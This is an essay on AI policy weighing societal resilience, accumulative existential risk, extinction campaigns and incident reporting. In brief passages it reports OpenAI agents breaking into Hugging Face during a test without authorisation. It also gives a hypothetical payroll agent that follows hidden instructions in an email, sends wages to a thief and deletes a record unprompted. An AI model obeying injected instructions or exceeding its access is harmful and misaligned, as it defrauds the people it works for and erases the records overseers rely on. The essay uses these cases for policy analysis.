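A government wouldn't have to choose between improving public understanding and preventing catastrophe if the same policies helped with both. Some researchers want to make society better at withstanding any harm from AI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that everyday harms from AI could build up into an existential catastrophe. And some people who fear extinction want to teach the public about the risk, in the hope that voters will make governments act.

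### Resilience

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made it their main answer to catastrophic risk. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread through important work just as slowly.

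They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. Someone who asks a chatbot for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords, and the chatbot often lacks the information to distinguish the two. They would rather strengthen the defences an attacker has to get past, such as email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff with security training.

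User skill is one layer of protection among several. In an invented example, criminals send 1,000 fraudulent emails. A filter stops 900, trained staff ignore half of the remaining 100, and the browser blocks half of the fake websites linked in the other 50, so 25 emails succeed. 50 would succeed without the training, and 250 without the filter.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups:

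| Aim | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Build knowledge and capacity | AI literacy, research on risks, technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Detect and limit harm | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spread control of AI | Openly released models, wide access for defenders, several regulators | Could make it harder to control |

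The paper calls the first three groups "no regret" policies, and they include both AI literacy and measures that people who fear catastrophe want. But a policy that helps in every possible future may help only a little, and it still costs money. The list shows that the two concerns are compatible, but not how much to spend on each.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. The risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Tools far faster than people at finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. But the transition to the internet was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds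 could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

They still oppose heavy restrictions on models, partly because freely downloadable ones are only months behind the best. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

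They also explain why governments have done so little of this. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to work together, while a president can restrict a few companies alone. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, since a country whose government can't coordinate would get neither the restrictions nor the resilience.

Resilience also leaves most of the cost to people outside the AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that their approach doesn't impose costs on those companies, but a hospital that has to buy better security because models have become more dangerous might disagree. The idea appeals to the industry. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares AI to electricity, which is now so safe that a child can turn on a light. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually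 mean?* that the foundation, a charity linked to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. If it spends that money on hospitals and schools, the industry will have paid part of the cost.

### What they now say about self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this might be possible, but thought people would automate AI research gradually. They also considered the speed of that research "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society, because the speed of adoption would determine how soon those effects came.

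Their position has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation whose first question is how to measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. They now take that possibility seriously and want early warning of it. They still think human institutions will set the pace of change, and that resilience, "the most neglected component today", must become central. They argue that many AI executives and many campaigners for a slowdown wrongly assume that AI's abilities alone determine what happens.

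Kapoor and colleagues don't concede that AI can already run its own research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The team sees a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. The rejections are good evidence that those agents couldn't replace a researcher. But a lot of AI research has checkable results, such as whether a model trains faster, so agents could speed it up considerably while people still chose the questions.

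The sharpest criticism of the 2025 essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It predicts that self-improvement will begin within two to ten years, and argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the group thinks this happened mostly without any decision by hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that many people who try AI use it rarely. The critics reply that hours of use are a poor measure, since an official needs only one session to get a tariff rate from a chatbot.

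Their stronger point is that AI companies are skilled, lightly regulated and quick to use their own models. If self-improvement happens there, slow adoption by hospitals won't delay it. They agree that progress will be gradual, but it could still be dangerously fast.

Events have contradicted part of the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important decisions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without anyone giving them access. On 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing* that AI was becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people could guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution in this kind of important work.

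This weakens the forecast more than it weakens the case for resilience. Stronger defences at Hugging Face could have stopped the agents, just as they could have stopped a criminal. But these defences take years to build, and the critics think there may be only a few years in which to build them. Resilience also relies partly on recovery, which would be impossible after extinction.

### Harms that build up

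Most stories about existential risk from AI, including the one about paper clips, turn on one decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller harms do the damage together. Her causal steps are roughly these:

1. Many different AI systems cause limited harms, such as convincing fakes, stolen data, lost jobs and intrusive surveillance.
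2. Each harm spreads through particular connections, for example from the labour market into politics.
3. The harms interact and make one another worse.
4. Institutions become less able to correct problems, so each new shock does more damage.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which nobody can recover.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fakes have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people turn on one another, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

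Public misunderstanding helps turn the blackout in this story into a collapse, though it doesn't cause the blackout. Kasirzadeh describes "epistemic insecurity", in which people have lost their shared ways of checking whether a document, a video or a message from a friend is real.

For example, suppose engineers can repair ten power failures a week and nine new ones occur, so they keep up. Then false rumours lead residents to ignore safety instructions and obstruct the crews, who now manage only eight repairs a week. With nine new failures a week, the backlog grows by one each week and reaches 52 after a year. It will grow faster if unrepaired failures also overload the rest of the grid.

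If Kasirzadeh is right, helping people recognise a real emergency message may slightly reduce existential risk. But a course that taught only suspicion could increase that risk, because people would ignore the real message along with the fake ones.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and gives the Covid pandemic as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic does show how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse could be irreversible. Connections can also carry food, engineers and money to places that need them.

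Her last step is therefore the least secure. She allows a weaker reading that is much easier to accept, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly that view. They think the gradual harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, and they worry more about ordinary commercial uses of AI than about the cyberattackers in her story.

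Her theory also gives little help with setting priorities, since almost any harm could contribute to a collapse. She admits that researchers still need ways to tell when a build-up of harms is becoming dangerous. She doesn't think one policy would be enough. She wants separate bodies to watch for harms in each sector and share what they find, but she also wants central control of the most advanced AI, much like the control of nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that kind of control would make society more fragile.

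### Teaching voters about extinction

Some campaigners against superintelligence work hard to reach the public. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary with a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies. It encouraged readers to send one to a friend because "we need all hands on deck", and noted that a member of Congress had held up the book in the chamber.

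The Future of Life Institute runs public campaigns too. The web page for its November statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), lists a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and a project called "Protect What's Human" under communications. In September, its policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to a joint statement by heads of state by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026).

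The democratic case for such campaigns goes roughly as follows:

1. Preventing extinction will require governments to impose costly limits on AI companies, perhaps for many years.
2. In a democracy, such limits are unlikely to pass, or to last, unless many voters want them.
3. Voters will want them only if they understand the danger.
4. So people who fear extinction should educate the public about it.

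Narayanan and Kapoor unintentionally support the second premise. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many people opposed California's 2024 safety bill because they didn't share its unstated assumptions. On this view, anyone who wants a halt must first persuade the public.

Whether the third premise holds depends on which limit is proposed. Many Americans already support independent safety standards without being very worried about extinction, and they may just want protection from fraud. But standards place little burden on voters. A long halt could delay new medicines and slow economic growth, and voters who had never accepted the reason for it might stop supporting it in the first recession.

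If the aim is informed consent, though, voters need more than a warning. A surgeon who wants a patient's consent has to explain the alternatives and the risks of the operation. Voters would likewise need to hear about the possible downsides of a halt, and why some experts think that restricting AI to a few companies would be dangerous. A book that argues for one answer can help inform voters, but it isn't enough on its own. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, since nobody checked what the audience at Soares's Harvard talk believed later.

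These campaigners agree with supporters of AI literacy that public ignorance is dangerous, but they want to teach different things. Knowing how to check a chatbot's answer isn't enough for a voter to decide whether to support a halt. The two groups' aims overlap in civic education, such as lessons on who decides whether to release a new model and how citizens can influence that decision.

### One incident report, several readers

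Public reporting of AI incidents is a more practical example of a shared policy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm" to people, property or the environment. These include violations of people's rights as well as threats to safety, so the same system could record a biased decision and an escaped AI agent.

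Suppose an AI agent runs a company's payroll. It reads an email with hidden instructions, sends an employee's wages to a thief and deletes the record, though the instructions didn't mention the record. A clerk notices that her colleague hasn't been paid and reports it to a public body. Different people could use her report in different ways:

| Reader | Useful details | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
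| Other users | The product's name and how the attack worked | Stop the agent from changing bank details |
| Workers | How many payments the clerk had to check each hour | Demand a lighter load, and resist unfair blame |
| People guarding against catastrophe | The agent deleted a record without instructions to do so | Test other models for the same behaviour |

Combining reports also reveals faults that no single user would recognise. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, an office that gives its agent 100 tasks a day will see it about once every three years and may dismiss it as a glitch. Across 10,000 such offices, it happens about ten times a day.

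The readers would disagree about the details. Users need the product's name within days. Safety researchers need a full account, including near misses, which a company may be more willing to provide in confidence. The clerk needs to be sure that her employer can't punish her. A short public notice and a longer confidential report could meet most of these needs. The American state laws do little for ordinary users because they will give the public only anonymised yearly summaries.

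Public bodies could start by reporting their own mistakes with AI. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested adding incident reports to an existing government standard on the use of algorithms, and possibly publishing them. Such a scheme might have recorded, before MPs asked, how Copilot misled West Midlands Police.

None of this works if developers don't report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that uncertainty about the scope of Europe's rules could leave serious incidents unreported. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

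Incident reporting would do almost nothing for a worker who loses her job to a system that works perfectly. It can help prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures give some warning.

### Where the aims conflict

*AI as Normal Technology* presents AI literacy both as preparation for risks and as a way to speed up adoption. The American government's education programme has the same two purposes. A government that promotes rapid adoption while asking companies to slow down is therefore working at least partly against itself.

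In principle, one policy could address the two concerns separately, by training nurses to use this year's AI models while forbidding companies to let AI design next year's. If the ban slowed development, it would also help teachers, because their courses would take longer to go out of date.

AI adoption pays for further development. If a national campaign led ten million people to buy a $20 monthly subscription, AI companies would collect another $2.4 billion a year and would probably spend some of it on stronger models. Adoption also makes a later halt more painful, because a system is much harder to switch off once a power grid depends on it. Training people to judge AI doesn't have to increase adoption. A good course can lead a company to decide against using AI for a particular job, although officials who measure success by the number of users will dislike that result.

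Releasing powerful models openly creates a harder conflict, because it can't be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend such releases because they give more people the means to defend themselves and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. They also want governments to be ready to change policy. But if a released model turned out to be uncontrollable, or very useful to terrorists, a government could ban further releases but couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

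Delaying release is a partial compromise. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. But a small hospital with no security staff would gain little from a few extra months unless someone also paid for people who knew how to use that time.
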